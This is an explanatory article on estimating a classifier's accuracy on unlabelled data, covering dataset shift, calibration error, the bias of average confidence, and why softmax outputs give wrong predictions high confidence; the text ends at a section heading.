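# Why overconfident classifiers mislead label-free accuracy estimates, and what calibration can repair

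## Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of moles into benign or malignant. Its accuracy on a dataset is the fraction of inputs it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which give the correct class for each input, but these are often unavailable for the data that matter. Label-free accuracy estimation tries to estimate accuracy from the inputs and the classifier's outputs alone. It is also called unsupervised accuracy estimation or automated model evaluation.

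### Who needs such an estimate

Some labels exist but come late. In card fraud, a bank learns which payments were fraudulent days or weeks afterwards, when customers report charges they did not make. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period" and gives longer ones for other fields: months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. Other labels cost too much, because an expert has to look at every case, and some never come at all. (A model that forecasts tomorrow's share prices has no such trouble. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, use it as their example of a case where ordinary checking works, one day late.)

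Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) motivate their estimator with an example from medical imaging in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a research centre has trained a model on magnetic resonance scans and a local hospital wants to use it. The research centre can report an accuracy of, say, 92%, but only on its own scans. The hospital acquires its images under a different protocol, and the brightness values in such scans usually have no fixed physical meaning. The hospital has a few thousand unlabelled scans and may have no specialist free to annotate them, but it must still decide whether to use the model.

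The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, is also interested in this problem. In its request for public comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, it asked how people currently measure how well AI-enabled devices perform in use and how they notice when performance drifts.

When accuracy can't be measured, the older approach is to monitor the inputs and raise an alarm when they change. As Kivimäki and colleagues point out, a change in the inputs need not reduce the model's accuracy, so such an alarm can lead a team to retrain a model that was working well. An accuracy estimate, if it can be trusted, shows more directly whether the model is still working.

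### From logits to confidence

Most of the methods start from what a neural network puts out just before it commits to an answer. For each input, a network with $c$ classes computes $c$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_c$, known as logits. They can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{c}e^{z_k}}.$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_j$, and that largest value is its confidence. With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network picks the first class with confidence 0.67. The softmax guarantees only that the values are positive and sum to 1. Whether a prediction with confidence 0.67 has a 67% chance of being right depends on the network and the data.

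Every estimate uses two datasets. Source data are labelled and resemble the network's training data; they are usually a validation set that the developers held back. Target data are new and unlabelled, and the goal is to estimate the network's accuracy on them. In the hospital case, the research centre's held-back scans are the source data and the hospital's scans are the target data.

### Three kinds of shift

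If source and target data came from the same distribution, there would be little to do, since the source accuracy would serve for both up to sampling noise. The difficulty lies in the ways they can differ. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. Their joint distribution splits in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y),$$

and the usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in one factor or another.

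Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The mix of inputs changes, but any given input has the same label as before. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the examples of medical diagnosis in a different population and image recognition under different lighting.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Fraud is the standard example. Criminals change their schemes while keeping their payments statistically similar to everyone else's, so a spending pattern that used to be innocent now often indicates theft.

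Under label shift (which Solozobov calls prior probability shift), the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, a specialist skin clinic sees a higher proportion of melanomas than a family doctor does, though the melanomas look no different. Label shift generally changes $p(y\mid x)$ as well, so an ambiguous mole is more likely to be malignant at the clinic.

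The kind of shift matters because some shifts leave no trace in unlabelled data. A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If the labels change meaning but the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of confidences stays the same too. Any estimate computed from those confidences is then unchanged, however far accuracy has fallen. Solozobov found this limit in an experiment that injected artificial shifts into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. His combined warning signals caught covariate shift and mixed shifts in every monitoring window, but missed concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. He was testing alarms rather than accuracy estimates, but the same limit applies to both.

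*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that unlabelled data and model outputs cannot determine a model's accuracy without an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. Every method in this field relies on such an assumption, stated or not. Most work on confidence-based estimates concerns covariate shift.

### Calibration, and the error that matters

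For confidence to say anything about accuracy, the two have to match in some sense. Calibration is the exact form of the match. A classifier is calibrated on a distribution if, for every confidence value $s$,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=s)=s.$$

A classifier is calibrated on a distribution if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right, 60% of those at 0.6 are right, and so on. Calibration depends on both the classifier and the data, so a classifier can be calibrated on source data but not on target data.

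No real classifier satisfies the definition perfectly, so people measure how far it falls short. The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, so that bin $B_m$ holds predictions of similar confidence. In each bin compute the accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

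The value depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The standard version uses bins of equal width. Kivimäki and colleagues prefer 20 bins that each hold the same number of predictions, because this makes the result less sensitive to the number of bins.

For estimating accuracy, though, ECE is not quite the right quantity, and the trouble is the absolute value. What matters is the signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole dataset:

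$$\text{signed gap}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Here overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Take two invented classifiers, each of which makes half its predictions with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.6:

| | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | Accuracy at confidence 0.6 | ECE | Mean confidence | Overall accuracy | Signed gap |
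|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

A and B have the same ECE, but A's mean confidence equals its accuracy, while B's is ten points too high. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of the signed gap cannot exceed the ECE. A small ECE on the target data would therefore guarantee a small gap there, but a large ECE would allow a gap of any size up to the ECE, in either direction. The signed gap also has the minor practical advantage of not depending on the choice of bins. Both measures require labels, so people can compute them on source data but not on the unlabeled target data.

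### Average confidence

The simplest estimator follows at once. Average confidence (AC) takes the mean confidence over the $n$ target inputs as the estimate of accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{AC}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the softmax value of class $j$ for input $i$. A calibrated radar detector whose confidence averages 0.9 on a batch of echoes should be right on about 90% of them, to take the example in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*.

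For years researchers used AC mainly as a baseline to beat and seldom asked when it should work. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that if a classifier is calibrated on the target distribution, AC is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy there. Overall accuracy is the chance of being correct at each confidence value, averaged over all predictions. Under calibration that chance equals the confidence itself, so overall accuracy equals average confidence. They also showed that the estimate becomes more stable as the number of predictions grows.

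On a finite batch, the actual accuracy will still differ from the estimate by chance. If 500 independent predictions each have a true 90% chance of being right, the batch's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap between the estimated and actual accuracy would be unremarkable.

AC doesn't strictly need full calibration. Its error on a dataset is exactly the signed gap on that dataset, so AC would work for classifier A in the table. But the gap has to be small on the target distribution. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) state a similar condition for test data and add that modern neural networks tend not to meet it, especially after a shift, when AC is usually too high.

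### An accuracy, or only a score

AC outputs an estimate of accuracy, but many methods in the same literature do not, and readers who confuse the two kinds of output misinterpret good results.

Chen and colleagues define the task as finding an estimate whose absolute difference from the true accuracy is small. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) likewise aims to minimise the estimate's absolute error, using a second model that maps summary statistics of the source and target data to a performance figure. The natural measure for such methods is the mean absolute error (MAE) over many target datasets, in percentage points of accuracy. An MAE of 3 means that the estimates are off by three percentage points on average.

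Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, instead look for a score that correlates strongly with accuracy across datasets. They evaluate the score with two measures. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, measures how well a straight line that predicts accuracy from the score accounts for the variation in accuracy, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, depends only on order, and equals 1 if the dataset with the higher score always has the higher accuracy.

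Neither $R^2$ nor $\rho$ measures how close a score is to the true accuracy. For example, if three target datasets have true accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% and scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the points lie exactly on a line, so $R^2$ and $\rho$ are both 1. But using the scores as accuracy estimates would give errors of 30, 20 and 10 points, an MAE of 20 points.

The scores are still informative, since accuracy here equals twice the score minus one. But finding the slope of 2 and the intercept of −1 requires datasets on which both the score and the accuracy are known, and measuring accuracy requires labels. Unlabelled data cannot supply these two numbers, because other lines are equally compatible with the same scores.

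In practice, researchers create the labelled datasets by altering existing ones. Deng and colleagues use ImageNet-C, which consists of 95 altered copies of the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies cover 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. The images keep their original labels, so the accuracy on every copy is known. Deng and colleagues fit a line to these copies and then check whether real datasets fall near it. With one of their networks and two widely used confidence-based scores, a set of sketches does not, and neither does ObjectNet, a set of photographs collected to reduce the usual biases of image datasets. Chen and colleagues had objected earlier that fitting a regression needs labelled data from a variety of distributions, which may be impractical to get, and that the fitted relation may fail on an unforeseen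 distribution.

Mean confidence can serve either as a score that correlates with accuracy or as a direct estimate of accuracy. Deng and colleagues evaluate it as a score and report an average $R^2$ of 0.956 on ImageNet photographs with simulated three-dimensional effects such as fog, and 0.772 on a dataset of bird species. These values measure how well a line fits the relationship between mean confidence and accuracy, not whether a mean confidence of 0.85 means 85% accuracy.

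Some tasks require only a ranking by accuracy. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), who designed their score in *MANO* to correlate linearly with accuracy, give the example of a team that has several unlabelled datasets and wants to annotate the hardest one first. Choosing the best of several candidate models for one new dataset also requires only a ranking. Deciding whether a model is accurate enough to deploy requires an estimate of the accuracy itself. To get one, Xie and colleagues fit a regression line on 90% of their datasets and use it to predict accuracy on the other 10%.

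Even after that step, the two measures rank the methods differently in one of their results. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in several visual styles, their score has a better average $R^2$ over three networks than mean confidence (0.854 against 0.768), but a worse MAE (3.07 against 1.82). I think this is weak evidence about which method is better, since Office-Home has only four styles and the held-out tenth must be tiny. But it is enough reason not to infer a small error in points from a high correlation.

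## How confident errors bias the estimate

Anyone with the labels can split the signed gap, which is the error of AC, into one part from wrong predictions and another from correct ones. The split shows how confident errors push the estimate up, and why the estimate is sometimes accurate despite them.

### The bias identity

Let $a$ be the accuracy on the target data, $s_c$ the mean confidence on correct predictions and $s_w$ the mean confidence on wrong ones. A fraction $a$ of the predictions has mean confidence $s_c$ and the rest has mean confidence $s_w$, so

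$$\mathrm{AC}=a\,s_c+(1-a)\,s_w.$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the bias:

$$\mathrm{AC}-a=(1-a)\,s_w-a\,(1-s_c).$$

Accuracy counts a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, but AC counts every prediction as its confidence. AC therefore overcounts each wrong prediction by its confidence and undercounts each correct one by $1-\text{confidence}$. It equals the true accuracy only when the total overcount matches the total undercount.

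For example, suppose a classifier gets nine out of ten predictions right, with confidence 0.95 on each of those nine and 0.45 on the one it gets wrong. The nine correct predictions add 8.55 to the total confidence instead of 9, and the wrong one adds 0.45 instead of 0. These errors cancel, so the total is 9 and AC is 0.90, which is the true accuracy.

Now suppose the data get harder and the classifier gets only six out of ten right, still with confidence 0.95 on correct answers and 0.45 on wrong ones. The six correct predictions fall short by 0.30 in total, while the four wrong ones add 1.80. AC is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the estimate is 15 points too high. This happens because there are more errors and fewer correct answers to offset them, even though the errors are no more confident than before.

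Rearranging the formula shows how far AC lags behind:

$$\mathrm{AC}=s_w+a\,(s_c-s_w).$$

If $s_c$ and $s_w$ stay fixed, AC falls by only $s_c-s_w$ points for each point of accuracy lost, which is half a point here. It would fall by a full point only if the classifier had confidence 1 on every correct answer and 0 on every wrong one. A softmax cannot produce a confidence of 0, because the largest of $c$ values that sum to one is at least $1/c$. AC can therefore match a fall in accuracy only if the classifier also becomes less confident by the right amount. With $s_w$ still at 0.45, $s_c$ would have to drop from 0.95 to 0.70 for AC to be correct at an accuracy of 0.60.

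Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, derive the same difference as a step toward a bound on calibration error. They call $s_w$ the classifier's overconfidence and $1-s_c$ its underconfidence. By this definition, even a perfectly calibrated classifier is usually both overconfident and underconfident. In their example, one class has a 75% chance of being correct on every input. A classifier that always picks this class with confidence 0.75 is calibrated, yet it has confidence 0.75 on all its errors. The bias is $0.25\times0.75-0.75\times0.25=0$. If the classifier instead has confidence 0.90, the bias is $0.25\times0.90-0.75\times0.10=0.15$.

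A calibrated classifier should get 25 out of 100 predictions wrong when its confidence in each is 0.75. Confident errors are therefore a problem only when there are more of them than the confidence implies, such as 40 instead of 25.

### How large the terms are in practice

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports $s_w$ for three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). The first two columns of figures come from that paper, and the other two follow from the identity.

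| | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors | What the errors add to AC | Mean confidence on correct answers that would make AC right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 1.5 points | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 4.0 points | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 13.7 points | 82.8% |

The MNIST classifier is the most confident on its errors, but it makes so few that they can't raise AC by more than 1.5 points. The CIFAR-100 classifier is less confident on its errors but makes twelve times as many, so they could raise AC by much more. The upward bias can't exceed $(1-a)\,s_w$, which is at most the error rate, so the largest possible bias is small for an accurate classifier and grows as accuracy falls.

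The bound also gives a minimum for the mean confidence of the errors when the bias is known. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a mean confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% for a ten-class image classifier on 1,000 images with no shift, so AC is 5.7 points too high. Only wrong predictions can push AC above accuracy, and they make up 7.6% of the total, so their mean confidence must be at least $0.057/0.076=0.75$.

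Confidence is still useful for picking out likely errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel also compared random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction on CIFAR-10, and the correct one had the higher confidence about 93% of the time. But that figure depends only on the order of the confidences, while AC depends on their values. Raising every confidence without changing the order would increase AC but leave the 93% the same.

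### One set of outputs, two accuracies

Suppose a classifier gives only three confidence values: 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50. The source data are 1,000 labelled inputs, and the target data are 1,000 unlabelled ones. The table shows two possibilities for how many target predictions are correct.

| Confidence | Source inputs | Correct on source | Target inputs | Correct on target, case A | Correct on target, case B |
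|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 475 | 400 | 300 | 380 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 300 | 150 | 225 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 90 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 540 | 755 |

On the source data the classifier is calibrated: it gets 95% right at confidence 0.95, 75% at 0.75 and 50% at 0.50. Both accuracy and AC are 0.80. On the target data, high confidence is rarer, and AC falls to

$$0.4\times0.95+0.3\times0.75+0.3\times0.50=0.755.$$

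In case B, the classifier is as accurate at each confidence value as it was on the source data, and AC exactly equals its accuracy of 0.755. In case A, the classifier is less accurate at every confidence value than it was on the source data. Its accuracy is 0.54, so AC is 21.5 points too high. The unlabelled outputs are identical in the two cases, so any estimate that uses only those outputs must be the same in both.

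The identity shows where the 21.5 points come from:

| | Source | Target, case A | Target, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $a$ | 0.800 | 0.540 | 0.755 |
| Mean confidence on correct answers, $s_c$ | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| Mean confidence on errors, $s_w$ | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.613 |
| Added by errors, $(1-a)\,s_w$ | 0.130 | 0.313 | 0.150 |
| Lost to doubt, $a\,(1-s_c)$ | 0.130 | 0.098 | 0.150 |
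| Bias of AC | 0 | +0.215 | 0 |

Nearly all of the bias in case A comes from the number of errors. These errors are only slightly more confident than those on the source data (0.679 against 0.650). If $s_c$ and $s_w$ had kept their source values, an accuracy of 0.54 would still have produced a bias of 21.1 points.

Covariate shift can produce case A without any concept shift, even though predictions at confidence 0.95 used to be right 95% of the time and are now right only 75% of the time. Suppose the inputs at this confidence are a mixture of easy ones, which the classifier always gets right, and hard ones, which it gets right half the time. The source data have 450 easy and 50 hard inputs at this confidence, which gives 475 correct answers. The target data have 200 of each, which gives 300. Every input has the same label as before and the same chance of a correct answer. Only the mixture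 has changed, and this does not show in the classifier's outputs because it gives both kinds of input the same confidence.

### When average confidence is unbiased

In case B the classifier is calibrated on the target data, and Kivimäki and colleagues proved that AC is unbiased under this condition. Let $S$ be the confidence of a prediction on a random target input, and let $C$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that $P(C=1\mid S=s)=s$ for every $s$. If this holds, AC computed from $n$ independent target inputs is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the accuracy $a$. It is unbiased because its average over many samples of size $n$ is $a$, and consistent because the probability that it falls within any given distance of $a$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

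The proof of unbiasedness takes one line:

$$a=E\bigl[P(C=1\mid S)\bigr]=E[S].$$

AC is the average of $n$ values of $S$, so its expected value is $E[S]$, which equals $a$.

For consistency, write $\mu=E[S]$. Since $S$ lies between 0 and 1, $S^2\le S$, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AC})=\frac{E[S^2]-\mu^2}{n}\le\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\le\frac{1}{4n}.$$

The variance goes to zero as $n$ grows, so by Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the estimate differs from its mean by more than any fixed amount also goes to zero.

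Under this assumption, AC is a surprisingly good estimator. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that accuracy measured on a labelled sample is, like AC, only an unbiased and consistent estimate of accuracy on the whole distribution. AC also varies less between samples. Across many samples of 1,000 inputs from the distribution in case B, measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and AC about 0.6. Measured accuracy varies more because a prediction with a 75% chance of being right counts as either 1 or 0, whereas AC counts it as 0.75.

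All of this depends on the classifier being calibrated on the target data. In the example, it is calibrated on the source data in both cases, but that doesn't help in case A.

### Why more data does not help

The bound on the variance never used calibration. It holds for any classifier, so AC always settles down as the sample grows. Without calibration, though, it settles on

$$E[S]=a+\text{signed gap}.$$

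In case A, AC has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on samples of 100 inputs, 0.6 points on samples of 1,000 and 0.06 points on samples of 100,000. Its bias is 21.5 points at every size. A team that collected a hundred times as much unlabelled data would get a much more stable estimate with the same bias.

The same problem affects error bars. Kivimäki and colleagues derive a confidence interval for the accuracy on a batch by treating each prediction as an independent coin toss whose chance of success is its confidence. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is like the ordinary binomial except that the chance of success can differ from one toss to the next. The intervals are valid if the classifier is calibrated. For the 1,000 target inputs in the example, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 78%, which is sensible in case B. The interval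 is exactly the same in case A, because the calculation accounts for chance variation in the number of correct predictions but not for errors in the confidences. The accuracy in case A is 54%, about 17 standard deviations below the estimate.

### Gaps that cancel

AC can also be right for a miscalibrated classifier, as it was for classifier A in the earlier comparison of ECE and signed gap. To see how far this goes, look at one confidence value at a time. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines the calibration error at confidence $p$ as

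$$\Delta_p=p-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p),$$

which is positive where the classifier is overconfident and negative where it is underconfident. The bias of AC is the average of these gaps, weighted by how often each confidence occurs.

Now add up the positive gaps, with their weights, and call the total $O$. Do the same for the sizes of the negative gaps and call that total $U$. Then

$$\text{bias}=O-U,\qquad \text{calibration error}=O+U.$$

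The ECE measures the sum $O + U$. Since neither $O$ nor $U$ can be negative, the earlier bound follows again, and the absolute bias equals the ECE when every gap has the same sign. In case A the three gaps are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, all positive, so the ECE is 0.215, the same as the bias. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for the sum and give a way to estimate $O$ and $U$ separately from labelled data. In one of their synthetic tests, $O$ and $U$ are equal, so mean confidence equals accuracy even though the classifier is miscalibrated.

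A third version of the running example, case C, has the same thing happen. The target outputs are as before, but 350 predictions are correct at confidence 0.95, 240 at 0.75 and 165 at 0.50:

| Confidence | Share of inputs | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.875 | +0.075 | +0.030 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.800 | −0.050 | −0.015 |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.550 | −0.050 | −0.015 |

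The accuracy and AC are both 0.755, but the ECE is 0.06. The classifier is overconfident on its most confident predictions and underconfident on the others, and these errors cancel out in AC.

This kind of success is fragile because it depends on the mix of confidences. Suppose the next batch has 70% of its inputs at confidence 0.95 and 15% at each of the other two values, with the accuracy at each value unchanged. AC is then 0.853 and the accuracy is 0.815, so AC now overestimates accuracy by nearly four points. In case B, the same change of mix would have no effect because the gap is zero at every confidence value. This is a good reason to prefer calibration at every confidence value to a signed gap that happens to be small.

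*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the signed gap alongside the ECE for language models that state their confidence in words. Their average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a gap of nine points.

Gaps can also cancel inside a bin. With a single bin, the ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap. Splitting a bin can only leave the ECE the same or raise it, because gaps that cancelled now count separately. Wenger and colleagues noticed that image classifiers often put most of their predictions into one or two of the usual 15 bins, which made the ECE too low, so they used 100 bins instead. But narrow bins hold few predictions, so their accuracies differ from their confidences by chance, and because the ECE uses absolute values, these differences all add to it. The ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, as Berta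 and colleagues note.

The bound still holds for any choice of bins, as long as the ECE and the bias are computed on the same data. *ShiftGuard* reports an ECE of 0.0488 for its classifier, which is smaller than the gap of 0.057 between the classifier's mean confidence and its accuracy. This is possible only because the two figures come from different sets of images. An ECE computed on source data does not limit the bias on target data. In the running example, the ECE is zero on the source, but the bias in case A is 21.5 points.

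## Why softmax gives wrong answers high confidence

The bias identity takes the confidence of wrong predictions as given. That confidence is often high partly because of the arithmetic of the softmax, which affects any classifier whose logits are slightly off. The other causes are how people train neural networks and how those networks behave far from their training data.

### An added error becomes a multiplied one

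Suppose the correct class probabilities for some input are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the softmax of the true logits 2, 1 and 0. A network gets the first and third logits right but overestimates the second by 3, so its logits are 2, 4 and 0. Their softmax is 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. The network therefore predicts the second class with confidence 0.87, although that class has only a 24% chance of being correct.

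In general, let $p_j$ be the right probability of class $j$, $s_j$ the softmax value that the network computes, and $\varepsilon_j$ the error in its logit. Then

$$\frac{s_j}{s_k}=e^{\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_k}\,\frac{p_j}{p_k}.$$

An error that adds 3 to a logit multiplies the odds of that class against any other by $e^3$, or about 20. An error of 5 multiplies them by about 148. Only differences between the errors on different logits matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

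This doesn't yet explain overconfidence, since an error can also lower confidence. If the network's only error were −0.5 on the first class, it would still predict that class, but with confidence 0.55 instead of 0.67.

### The maximum selects upward errors

Errors large enough to reorder the classes have a different effect. The table shows the effect of adding an error of +3 or −3 to each true logit in turn.

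| Error | Network's logits | Predicted class | Confidence | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on the first | 5, 1, 0 | first | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| +3 on the second | 2, 4, 0 | second | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| +3 on the third | 2, 1, 3 | third | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| −3 on the first | −1, 1, 0 | second | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| −3 on the second | 2, −2, 0 | first | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| −3 on the third | 2, 1, −3 | first | 0.73 | 0.67 |

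The confidence is too high in every row, including the three where the error lowered a logit. It averages 0.79, while the chance of being correct is 0.43. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which tends to be one whose own logit is too high or for which the other classes' logits are too low.

Picking the most probable class can cause overconfidence even when each class's probability is right on average. Suppose two classes are equally likely, so their logits should be equal, but the first logit is randomly either 2 higher or 2 lower than the second. The first class gets probability 0.88 half the time and 0.12 the other half, which averages to the correct 0.50. But the network always predicts the class that got 0.88, so its confidence is always 0.88 even though it is right only half the time.

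The same holds for any number of classes. If each $s_j$ averages to the right $p_j$ over the random errors, then

$$E\bigl[\max_j s_j\bigr]\;\ge\;\max_j E[s_j]=\max_j p_j\;\ge\;P(\text{correct}).$$

The first inequality holds because the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The last holds because no way of picking a class beats always picking the most likely one. The winner's curse in auctions is a similar problem, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most.

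Selection matters most on hard inputs. Here are the same two-class errors of ±2 with different true logit differences:

| True difference | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | +0.34 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.04 |

When the true difference is 3 or 4, an error of 2 can't change the prediction, but it lowers the confidence on average because a probability near 1 has more room to fall than to rise. The same errors therefore make the classifier underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on hard ones.

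This gives a simple model of a shift's effect. Suppose 19% of the source inputs have a true difference of 0 and the rest have a true difference of 3. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two groups cancel, so AC and accuracy are both about 0.87. If the target data are split evenly between the two groups, accuracy falls to 0.73 but AC stays at 0.87, even though the errors in the logits are no larger than before.

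### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss, which is the average of $-\log s_y$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct class. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, separate the logits into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a length. They prove that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 never changes the prediction and never lowers its confidence. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.14, and tripling them reduces it to 0.05. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

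Wrong predictions push the other way, because larger logits increase their loss. To see where the balance lies, take two classes and suppose that the logits differ by the same amount $m$ on every example and that a fraction $a$ of the predictions are correct. After multiplying the logits by $t$, the loss is

$$-a\log\sigma(tm)-(1-a)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(tm)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

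Log loss is lowest when the confidence $\sigma(tm)$ equals the accuracy $a$, so it rewards calibration, but only on the training data. A large network can get nearly every training example right. If it gets them all right, $a=1$, the loss has no minimum at any finite scale $t$, and the confidence moves towards 1 during training. Accuracy on new data is lower, but nothing in training has lowered the confidence to match.

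The classic evidence for this comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared two network designs on CIFAR-100, the five-layer LeNet from 1998 and a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. LeNet's mean confidence was close to its accuracy, but the ResNet's was well above its own. The paper also tracked a ResNet on test data during training. The network's log loss rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so it was overfitting its probabilities even as its predictions improved.

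Guo and colleagues found that ECE rose with network depth and width. It was also higher with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that any of these caused the miscalibration.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of logit size more directly. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that its logit vectors grew longer during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which were new to the network and belong to none of its classes. In one illustration, the network gave confidence 1.0 to an image of each kind. After training with a loss that ignores the vector's length, it gave 0.66 to the CIFAR-10 image and 0.14 to the house number, where 0.10 is the lowest possible confidence with ten classes. Since only the loss had changed, this is good evidence that large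 logits cause much of the confidence on unfamiliar images. The result is less informative about accuracy estimates, because a house number has no correct class here.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared 420 image classifiers on eight tasks under realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or camera location. Some networks were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly smaller number, so pushing the confidence to 1 no longer gives the lowest loss. Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for concentrated outputs. Among networks trained from scratch and given no later correction, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of plain cross-entropy.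 However, calibration on the source data often got worse.

### Far from the training data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear: the input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and scale it up to $tx$ with growing $t$. As *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks (2023)* explains, a single linear piece describes the network from some point on:

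$$f(tx)=t\,Vx+b.$$

The differences between the logits then grow in proportion to $t$. If the logits are $0.2t$, $0.1t$ and 0, the confidence is 0.37 at $t=1$, 0.67 at $t=10$ and 0.99 at $t=50$. As $t$ grows, the confidence tends to 1 unless two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. The network can therefore become more confident as the input becomes less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always give high confidence far from the training data. One remedy, from the 2023 paper, is to add an extra class whose probability overtakes the others there.

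The argument assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't produce arbitrarily high confidence this way, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection (2021)* points out. A blurred photograph isn't far away in this sense either, so the result probably explains little of the overconfidence on blurred or noisy images. It is more relevant to payment amounts and sensor readings. It could also affect magnetic resonance scans, whose brightness has no fixed scale. A hospital that forgot to standardise brightness might feed the network the scaled-up inputs that the theorem describes.

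### Does the softmax accumulate errors?

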